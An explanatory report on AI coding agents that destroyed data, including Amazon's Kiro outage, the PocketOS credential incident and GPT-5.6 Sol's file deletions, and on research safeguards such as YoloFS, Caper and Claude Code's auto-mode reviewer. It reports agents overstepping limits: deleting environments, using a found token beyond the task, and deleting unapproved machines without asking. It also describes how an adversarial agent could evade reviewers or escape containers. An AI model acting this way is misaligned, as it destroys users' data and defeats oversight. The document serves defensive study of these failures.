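AWS customers use Cost Explorer to track their spending. Citing four people familiar with the matter, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that the tool was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. The sources said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. One senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

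Amazon published a reply the next day, attributing the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, because the fault was in a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It added that the interruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. In a statement quoted in full in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

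Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. The Decoder thought this fit poorly with the claim of user error. But peer review is a normal remedy for user error too, so the new rule isn't evidence for either account.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. The broad role let an agent delete a production environment, and the newspaper's sources explain why it did. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't mean an engineer would have chosen to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

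Several points remain in dispute or unclear:

- Whether Kiro deleted the environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's reply neither confirmed nor denied it.
- How long the interruption lasted. Amazon called it "brief" and gave no duration to set against the 13 hours.
- Whether there was a second AWS outage. The Financial Times reported an earlier one involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. So both sides accept that there was a second event, but not where.
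- What the approval rule was before December. The newspaper's sources described a second approval as normal, while Amazon lists mandatory peer review among the safeguards it added. Perhaps the earlier rule allowed exceptions.

Reports of another approval rule concern separate outages on Amazon's retail site in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a requirement and says only one of the outages involved AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in that outage, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Tighter permissions for the agent would have made no difference, because a person took the action.

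### Found and inherited credentials

The agent at PocketOS used a credential it had found, which somebody had left within its reach for another purpose. According to the Financial Times, Kiro inherited the engineer's permissions because it was running on the engineer's behalf. Both kinds of access let an agent do far more than its task required, but a company has to look for them in different places.

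An inherited credential is fairly easy to find. Someone at Amazon who looked up the engineer's role before December could have seen that it was too broad and known what Kiro could do with it. But at PocketOS, a review of the agent's assigned access might have listed only staging. The token was in an unrelated file, and its name or purpose would have suggested that it managed domains. To know what an agent can do, a company has to check every file the agent can read for working keys.

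The usual remedy for inherited access is to give the agent its own account, with fewer rights than the engineer has. The engineer may also have too many rights. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI. Narrowing the engineer's role also limits the access an agent inherits from it.

A separate account does not help if the agent can pick up its user's keys from a file. The remedy is to keep keys out of the agent's reach, and to limit what the remaining ones can do and how long they last. Railway now tells developers to choose the narrowest token that will do the job. It also lets agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach,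 and no token stays on the disk. An agent that also has a terminal can still send requests directly to Railway if it finds a token, as the one at PocketOS did, so Abdelwahab's claim that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because this connection has a fixed set of tools is too strong. A sandbox that blocked Railway's address would have stopped the PocketOS agent, but a developer who uses an agent to manage Railway has to allow that address.

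The distinction is not absolute, since Crane's token was powerful only because it carried the rights of the account that created it. An agent that finds an account token gets the account owner's access, even if the owner never ran the agent.

### If either agent had been adversarial

If the PocketOS agent had been following an attacker's instructions or pursuing an aim of its own, the written rules would have been useless, because they only work on an agent that tries to follow them. Some of the other safeguards would have been much more effective.

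Crane proposed that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. His first example, typing the volume's name, could well have saved his database, since an agent that believed it was working in staging might have noticed from the name that it wasn't. But an agent can type a name, so this would not stop an adversarial one. His other suggestions, a text message or an email to a person, are better against an adversary as long as the agent cannot read the person's messages.

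The 48-hour delay works only if someone notices the deletion in time. When an agent deletes a live database by mistake, customers complain within minutes. An adversary could choose a database that nobody uses at weekends, or do the damage some other way, for example by altering records a few at a time. The workflow Abdelwahab describes also includes a signal that overrides the wait, so the delay holds only if an adversary can't use the stolen credential to send that signal.

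Delays and backups don't prevent theft. An adversarial agent with Crane's token might have copied the rental companies' customer records without deleting anything, so no outage would have alerted anyone. Most of Railway's changes in the days after the incident make deletion reversible. That was the right priority after an accident, but limiting what the token could read would have done more to protect against an attacker.

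Railway's disaster backups should protect data well against an adversary trying to destroy it, because Railway runs them itself and nothing in its account of the incident suggests that a customer's token can reach them. This protection may be the only advantage of a backup that the customer cannot see.

Narrower tokens and keeping production credentials out of staging would also work against an adversarial agent, but both have to be applied more thoroughly. A mistake-prone agent may use the first key it finds, so removing that key may be enough to prevent the accident, but an adversarial agent has reason to try every key it can find. A single forgotten account token could therefore undo the other protections.

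At Amazon, a narrower role would have limited what Kiro could do, whatever its aims. Peer review is a less certain safeguard. A reviewer who saw a plan to delete a production environment would probably have stopped it, and a mistake-prone agent has no reason to hide such a plan. But an adversarial agent could split the change into harmless-looking steps or describe it misleadingly. An agent can also bypass review if it finds a credential for a route that doesn't require it. Kiro asks before it acts by default, but users can configure it to ask less.

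Safeguards that fail against an adversary can also fail against mistakes, because a mistaken agent doesn't always give up or ask its user when something blocks it. The agent at PocketOS hit a problem with its credentials and looked for another, apparently still trying to finish its task. If Railway had refused the domain token, the agent might have asked Crane for help, or it might have searched the next file. Abdelwahab's impression is that agents that make a mistake tend to keep going, and sometimes make things worse while trying to fix it. A company worried only about accidents therefore still needs to check what else the agent can reach after the first refusal.

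## Accidental file deletion and the ability to undo

PocketOS lost its data on a hosting company's servers, but a coding agent can also do serious damage on the computer it runs on. In July 2026, developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, had deleted their files. A sandbox would probably have stopped most of these deletions, but people often turn sandboxing off because it interferes with ordinary work. Two research systems from the same year let the agent make changes that can be undone later.

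### GPT-5.6 Sol and the home directory

Within days of GPT-5.6's release, there were reports that it had deleted users' files. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, covers several developers who lost files or whole databases. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the AI investor Matt Shumer was using Codex in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra. During a cleanup task, a sub-agent (an agent started by another agent to do part of the work) deleted most of his home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and keys.

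On July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained what OpenAI had found in "a handful of reports". In the statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, the deletions most commonly happened like this:

1. The user was running Codex with full access, without the sandbox or automatic review. By default, according to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, a sandbox typically limits Codex to the current project's folder.
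2. The model wanted a temporary directory and tried to get one by changing HOME. This is an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read, and it holds the location of the user's home directory.
3. The model then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

The second step can be useful in testing. Many programs keep their settings in whatever folder HOME names, so a developer can point HOME at an empty folder, test a program without touching the real settings, and delete the folder afterward. Sottiaux did not say why the deletion hit the real directory. One possible explanation is that a new value for HOME often applies only to the command that sets it, so if the agent deletes "$HOME" in a separate command, the shell fills in the original value. The text of the deletion command is the same whether HOME names the temporary folder or the real one, much as GitLab's deletion command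 would have looked the same on either server.

Sottiaux called this an honest mistake, which seems right. Nothing in the diagnosis suggests that the model was trying to get around a limit, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in a containment failure the same month. The diagnosis explains the lost home directories but not the lost databases. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* slightly overstates the diagnosis by reporting that the deletions "almost always" follow this pattern.

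OpenAI had some warning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model must finish a task without overwriting a user's changes and data. Sol scored 0.83 and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.88. OpenAI described Sol's score as "slightly below" GPT-5.5's, but if the scores are success rates, the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%. OpenAI had added cautionary prompts to earlier models to prevent overwriting, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an internal case in which a user approved removing three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and deleted the workspaces on them.

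Sottiaux said that OpenAI did not want this behavior even in full-access mode and that it happened "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. Since a fix in August, Codex checks the target of a deletion before running it, and users can no longer enter full-access mode unintentionally, according to Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent*, which cites The Decoder. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse variables such as HOME for temporary files and gave the model more safety training.

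Verifying the target is probably the most useful of these changes, because it doesn't depend on how the error came about. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac with a command that listed three project folders and then, by accident, "~/", shorthand for the home directory. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of the error. An instruction about HOME would not have prevented this, but a check on the target could have. Such a check covers only deletions, however. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger reported that a later model, GPT-6 Sol, did heavy damage after being asked for a reboot, though this is one user's unverified account.

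### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, made the first systematic study of how agents misuse file access. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 agent harnesses. Most (205) came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US database of software vulnerabilities. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

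The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (working demonstrations of an attack) and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They analyzed 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions.

Of the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached outside the project. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user could not recover all the data.

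The causes overlap, so one report can count under several headings:

- The model was a cause in 168 reports. It took a wrong action in 130, for example deleting files when the user wanted them archived. It failed to follow an instruction in 56, and in 28 of those the instruction had dropped out of the model's context during a long session. It followed an attacker's planted instructions in 21.
- The harness was a cause in 218. In 77, rules for the harness's own file tools did not apply to shell commands. In 52, a filter judged the text of a command and missed its effect. In 41, the sandbox blocked legitimate work or left the damaged files exposed.
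- The user's review was a cause in 105. In 80 of these the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

Wrong actions outnumber prompt injections by about six to one in the study, but this ratio may overstate how much more common mistakes are, because people are more likely to notice a missing folder than a stolen key. The affected user never found out in 8% of the cases where this could be determined, and those cases came from security researchers. The study also can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions went well.

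The findings on sandboxes help explain why someone might have run GPT-5.6 Sol without one. A sandbox can block a test suite or a build that needs files elsewhere on the computer. The harness then offers to rerun the command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off altogether. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

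### One build command in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an agent filesystem named after the "YOLO mode" in which an agent runs without approvals. It sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary filesystem and has three mechanisms, which they explain with a single command.

Suppose an agent runs `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program and the outside packages it uses. One of those packages is malicious. Its build script tries to read the user's SSH key, which can give access to other computers, and to change the user's shell configuration. An approval prompt would show only "cargo build", which looks harmless.

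Progressive permission controls access to the key. By default, YoloFS prompts the user before anything reads from the home directory, so it pauses the script and shows which file the script is trying to read. The user can refuse once or permanently, and YoloFS denies access if nobody answers in time. The rule applies to the file, whichever program tries to open it. The user doesn't have to write a complete policy in advance, because the prompts appear as the agent works.

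YoloFS stages changes to files by writing each new version to a separate store. The agent sees the new versions and can keep working with them, but the original files stay unchanged until the user commits the changes at the end of the session.

Snapshots let the agent undo one command without losing the rest of its work. After the build, YoloFS records the state of the files and shows the agent what changed and which accesses YoloFS blocked. If the agent recognizes the attack, it can return to the snapshot taken before the build and try a different package. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned states, so the agent can reverse a mistaken rollback and the user can see what happened.

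Git offers a weaker form of this because it tracks only selected files inside the project and keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete.

To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and rolled it back in eight tasks, but accepted the changes as part of the job in the other three. When a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it, for example, Claude noticed the deletion but took it for normal deployment behavior. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

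That last protection depends on the user reading the list of changes, and the experiment did not test whether users do. Its projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test on the Linux kernel, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files, and nobody would review that many one by one.

The other drawbacks of YoloFS look small. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex with its own sandbox did about as well, succeeding 100% of the time with 0.4 interruptions per task. Reading and writing files took about as long as usual, and the kernel commit added 3.5 seconds. But YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it could not have protected the files on Shumer's Mac.

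### Caper: judging a command by its effects

In YoloFS, the agent that ran a command is also the first to judge the result. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give that job to a separate model. Their system, Caper, handles each shell command as follows:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what the command does, and holds back the output.
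3. It condenses the record into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and reads of protected files such as credentials.
4. A reviewer model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the agent ran a project script whose name suggested it checked dependencies. The command's text didn't reveal what the script would do, but the report showed that it had read a file of credentials and then tried to connect to outside addresses, so the reviewer blocked it.

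Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks that need only shell commands, and the obvious way to do each task causes harm. In 275 of them, someone has planted instructions in files or tool output; in 174, the danger is the agent's own error; and in 233, the user explicitly requests something that turns out to be dangerous. The other, YoloFS-Ext, extends the YoloFS tasks to 102 dangerous ones. Each dangerous task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always an error.

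They compared Caper with six existing systems. CARE relies mainly on fixed rules. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models that classify requests or actions as safe or unsafe. The other two are YoloFS and Claude Code's auto mode. The figures are percentages of tasks:

| System | SABER: harm | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
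|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| CARE | 15.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | 18.8 | 44.7 | 94.1 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
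| Caper | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same reviewer model. Letting the reviewer see the effects, as Caper does, cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9% where a tool hid the damage, but only from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto mode figures may differ from those for the product Anthropic ships.

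In another experiment, the reviewer predicted a command's effects from the files it referred to, without running it. Harm on YoloFS-Ext was 3.9%, lower than Caper's 7.8%, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, against Caper's 1.0%. A cautious reviewer can therefore prevent most of the harm without running anything, if users will tolerate it blocking most harmless commands too. The quality of the reviewer also matters a lot, since harm was 33.3% with a weaker model even when it was given the observed effects.

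YoloFS did worse here than in its own evaluation. The agent rolled something back in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 tasks where it rolled nothing back, 33 ended in harm. These figures seem to leave out the user's final review, which might have caught some of the damage. On SABER, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS than with no approval at all. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that nobody can take back once the agent has sent them. That explains a lack of improvement but not an increase in harm. The increase is only 1.5 percentage points, though, which could easily be chance with one run per task.

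Caper adds a modest delay. The reviewer typically took 3.2 seconds per decision, and the sandbox added half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The larger drawback is that the agent safely completed fewer tasks on SABER, 48.6% with Caper compared with 57.4% without any approval, because it more often declined or stopped to ask.

### Why undo suits mistakes

A filter can block a bad command only if its rules cover it, and few people writing rules for Codex would have anticipated that a temporary folder could turn out to be the home directory. Undo needs only a copy of the earlier state, so it also works for errors nobody predicted.

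A mistake-prone agent can also help repair the damage, because it is working toward the user's goal. If a list of changes shows that a formatter deleted the documentation, the agent has reason to restore the files and try another approach. A hijacked or rogue agent that meant to delete them would see the same list and leave them deleted. Undo also works in the `cargo build` example because the attacker controls the package but not the agent, which is still working for the user.

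Self-correction should work better for honest mistakes than for overreach. An agent can see from the list of changes that it deleted the wrong folder, but if it thought a deletion was helpful, it will probably still think so afterward, as Claude did with the deployment script. Catching overreach therefore requires review by the user at the end of the session or by a separate model, as in Caper.

Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% and only later in 10%. Staging cannot undo changes the user has already committed, so it does not replace ordinary backups.

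### Harm that undo cannot reverse

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a leak, such as an attacker learning a password, so YoloFS and Caper have to prevent leaks in advance, as a conventional permission system does. YoloFS asks before a program reads a sensitive file. Caper cuts off the network and holds back a command's output until the reviewer has decided.

Undo also does not reverse changes on other computers. Restoring files on the developer's machine would not have brought back PocketOS's volume, which was on Railway's servers. In one of Caper's tests, a migration command dropped three tables from a database stored as a file in the project. The report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. If the database had been on a remote server, Caper would have detected only an attempt to connect.

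Switching off the network also blocks legitimate work, such as downloading packages. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing downloads from approved sites, since the downloaded files stay in the container and a rollback removes them. For other traffic, they suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder response. The reviewer could then see what the agent tried to send, but a task that needs a real response from a remote service could not finish.

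Both systems also fail if the agent can delete the snapshots, which would make any damage permanent, or edit the report of effects, which would let it hide the damage. YoloFS runs the agent's commands inside its own filesystem, and the kernel blocks those commands from changing the rules or committing changes. Caper relies on the container to keep the agent away from its records. A mistake-prone agent is unlikely to damage the snapshots or the report by accident, but a rogue agent could remove the protection by escaping the container.

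An adversary may not need to escape to get harm past Caper. Caper observes a command once, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could delay the harm, spread it over several innocent-looking commands, or plant text in the report to mislead the reviewer. SABER includes planted instructions, but neither benchmark has an attacker who adapts to Caper, so Caper's miss rate against such an attacker could be much higher.

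## Claude Code's auto mode: a model that approves or blocks actions

Unlike Caper's reviewer model, the one in Claude Code's auto mode has to approve or block a command before it runs, based on the command and the conversation that led to it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company first offered auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan, as a safer alternative to skipping approvals. Anthropic tuned the reviewer to catch overreach and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both from its testing.

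### Approval fatigue

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans and only 3% of its requests to run something, which suggests that they read plans more closely. Plans may also just contain more to disagree with.

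The data on settings is stronger evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Of these rules, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had turned approvals off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off. Zhong and colleagues also found in their incident reports that users approved everything in advance to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

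A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, attributes some approvals to fatigue and pressure to deliver, and warns that tools should not treat them as permission for future actions. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. That may be a better use of their attention than approving each action, but an interruption would have come too late at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

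Some companies had started building their own reviewers. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, wrote a script that sent each pending action to a small model. It approved the routine 90% and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. The engineer dropped the project when auto mode came out.

### Which actions reach the reviewer

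Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has approved by rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer model, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations outside the project.

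A broad allow rule in the first tier would make the third tier pointless, so Claude Code suspends rules that let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command, when a session enters auto mode. Narrower rules stay in force. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a command with a destructive argument run without review, and it offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer.

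The second tier now has exceptions too. Claude Code treats its own settings, git's internal folder and the user's shell startup files as protected paths. In auto mode, edits to these paths generally go to the reviewer, even when the paths are inside the project.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block if in doubt. The action runs if the reviewer allows it; otherwise, the same model reviews the same information again, but reasons before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so the model reasons only about the ones it flagged. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

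Claude Code has separate rules for a few deletions. If it recognizes that a command would remove the home directory or another critical folder, it asks the user in the terminal and refuses if nobody answers within two minutes. The reviewer also blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command identifies the folder only by a variable that hasn't been set in the conversation, because the conversation doesn't show what would be deleted. Claude can try again with the actual path written out. Both rules guard against accidents like those in which GPT-5.6 Sol deleted people's home directories.

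### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions. Claude Code removes everything else the agent wrote, along with the results of its actions.

Auto mode removes the agent's explanations from the reviewer's input so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. An overreaching agent usually has a plausible reason for its actions, and may believe it. Anthropic gives the example "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Because the reviewer never sees this claim, it has to look for the approval in the user's own messages. This also helps against a rogue agent that conceals its motives, as long as the action itself breaks a rule.

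It removes the results because planted instructions arrive in them, and the reviewer cannot follow an instruction it never reads.

Anthropic also tried changing what the reviewer saw. The reviewer did worse on overreach when it saw the agent's explanations and the results, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the agent's actions, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

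Removing the results can leave the reviewer without information it needs to judge an action. If a user writes "cancel my job", the agent looks up the job's number and issues a command containing only that number. The reviewer hasn't seen the lookup, so it can't tell whose job it is or whether the agent made the number up. Anthropic accepted this limitation and wrote that the reviewer rarely needs the results.

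Claude Code has since restored some of the reviewer's context. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it now checks for such work and shows the reviewer what it found. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. Claude Code gathers these facts directly, so the agent can't add its own interpretation.

### How it decides what the user has authorized

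The reviewer starts from the assumption that the user has authorized only what the user asked for, and that anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorized. It treats "can we fix this?" as a question and not as an instruction to go ahead. Anthropic's current documentation describes four levels of rules:

1. Hard denies block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who really wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
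2. Soft denies block other risky actions by default, such as production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and force-pushes, which can overwrite the history of a shared repository.
3. Allow exceptions lift a soft deny for routine cases, such as installing packages that the project already lists.
4. Explicit intent lifts the remaining soft denies if the user's message describes the exact action.

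The last level requires the user to authorize the action specifically. "Clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic notes that "you can force-push" isn't enough either, because it doesn't name a branch. An approval covers one action unless the user says it also applies to later ones.

If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the reviewer rereads the ban from the conversation each time, so the ban can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a guarantee matters.

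One case from Anthropic's log shows how the parts fit together. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Auto mode would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The agent lists the branches in the shared repository. This changes nothing, so the command runs without review.
2. The agent picks out the branches whose names match a pattern and writes a command to delete them from the shared repository. This is neither a read nor a file edit, so it goes to the reviewer.
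3. The first stage flags the deletion.
4. The second stage compares the command with the request. The deletion is irreversible, the request is vague, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The reviewer blocks the command.
5. Claude receives the refusal, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to route around the block. It might delete only local branches, or ask.
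6. If the user replies with the names of the remote branches to delete, the reviewer can treat that as explicit intent and let the command run.

The user's own rules could keep this deletion from reaching the reviewer. Git deletes a remote branch with a form of its push command, so a rule that approves all pushes would probably approve the deletion too.

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users cannot change these limits. Anthropic calls this a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. In March, an unattended session ended when it reached a limit, because there was nobody to ask. Now Claude keeps working in such a session, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This makes sense for an agent that makes mistakes, since a few wrong blocks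 shouldn't ruin an overnight job, but it gives an adversarial agent more attempts.

### The March 2026 evaluation

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real Claude Code actions by its employees, which show how often auto mode blocks harmless work. The second was 52 real cases of overreach, and the third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

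| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by reducing wrong blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. But it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught, more than doubling the miss rate on overreach. Using only the first stage would have been safer, but it would have interrupted people about 20 times as often, and many would probably have turned auto mode off.

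The 17% is very uncertain because it represents nine misses in only 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate for new cases may also be higher, because Anthropic used these same cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the reviewer should see. The cases also leave out any overreach that nobody noticed, since they came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward.

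In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified a dangerous command, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In one example the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes), which doesn't mention force-pushing. In others the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

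This fits Qu and colleagues' view that overreach is an authorization problem. A force-push looks dangerous in any conversation, but whether the user agreed to it depends on a few ambiguous words.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

An independent test in April 2026 produced a much worse figure. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorized actions (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for four kinds of operations work: cleaning up branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting old artifacts (files left over from builds or experiments). Each request makes the goal clear but leaves open which targets the user means, how far the action should reach or how risky it is.

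In Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent made 253 changes, 142 of which went beyond the user's authorization. Auto mode blocked 27 of those 142 and let the other 115 through. Claude Opus judged which changes were authorized, and people checked its judgments.

Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from the second tier. Of the changes, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which the reviewer never checks. When the agent didn't find the command-line tool it expected, it often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Anthropic had assumed that project edits were low-risk because version control can reverse them. That is true of source code, but less so of a file that controls which jobs or services are running.

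The reviewer also did badly on the actions it did see, missing 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocking 31.9% of the authorized ones. It blocked both kinds at about the same rate, so on these tasks its decisions were almost unrelated to what the user had authorized. It did somewhat better on sweeping actions. According to Machine Heart, the overall miss rate was 94.4% for requests about a single object and 77.6% for those with the widest reach.

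Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to a different workload and don't think the two results conflict. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later gave a more specific explanation in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and two other agents. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%).

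They then found that a reviewer could not have known that 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions across the three agents were unauthorized, because each of the 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete stale experiment artifacts for a range of tickets, and the agent proposed deleting some that belonged to another person. The benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own artifacts, but the request did not mention this.

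When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope, Claude Code's reviewer missed 8% of the same actions, down from 67%, and wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2%. (The 67% differs from the 54% above because the reviewer's decisions vary between runs. Three passes over the same 24 actions gave 13, 10 and 16 misses.) When the agent itself saw the scope sentence from the start, it proposed no unauthorized actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

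The miss rate therefore depends heavily on how much the user has said. Somebody had recognized each of Anthropic's 52 cases as overreach, whereas most of the cases in AmPermBench were detectable only with the answer key. Ordinary use probably lies between the two. The 8% figure is optimistic because Yang and colleagues wrote the scope sentences from the answer key, and real users will forget things.

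Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell to 1 in 24, but only because Opus refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code blocks any action that gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

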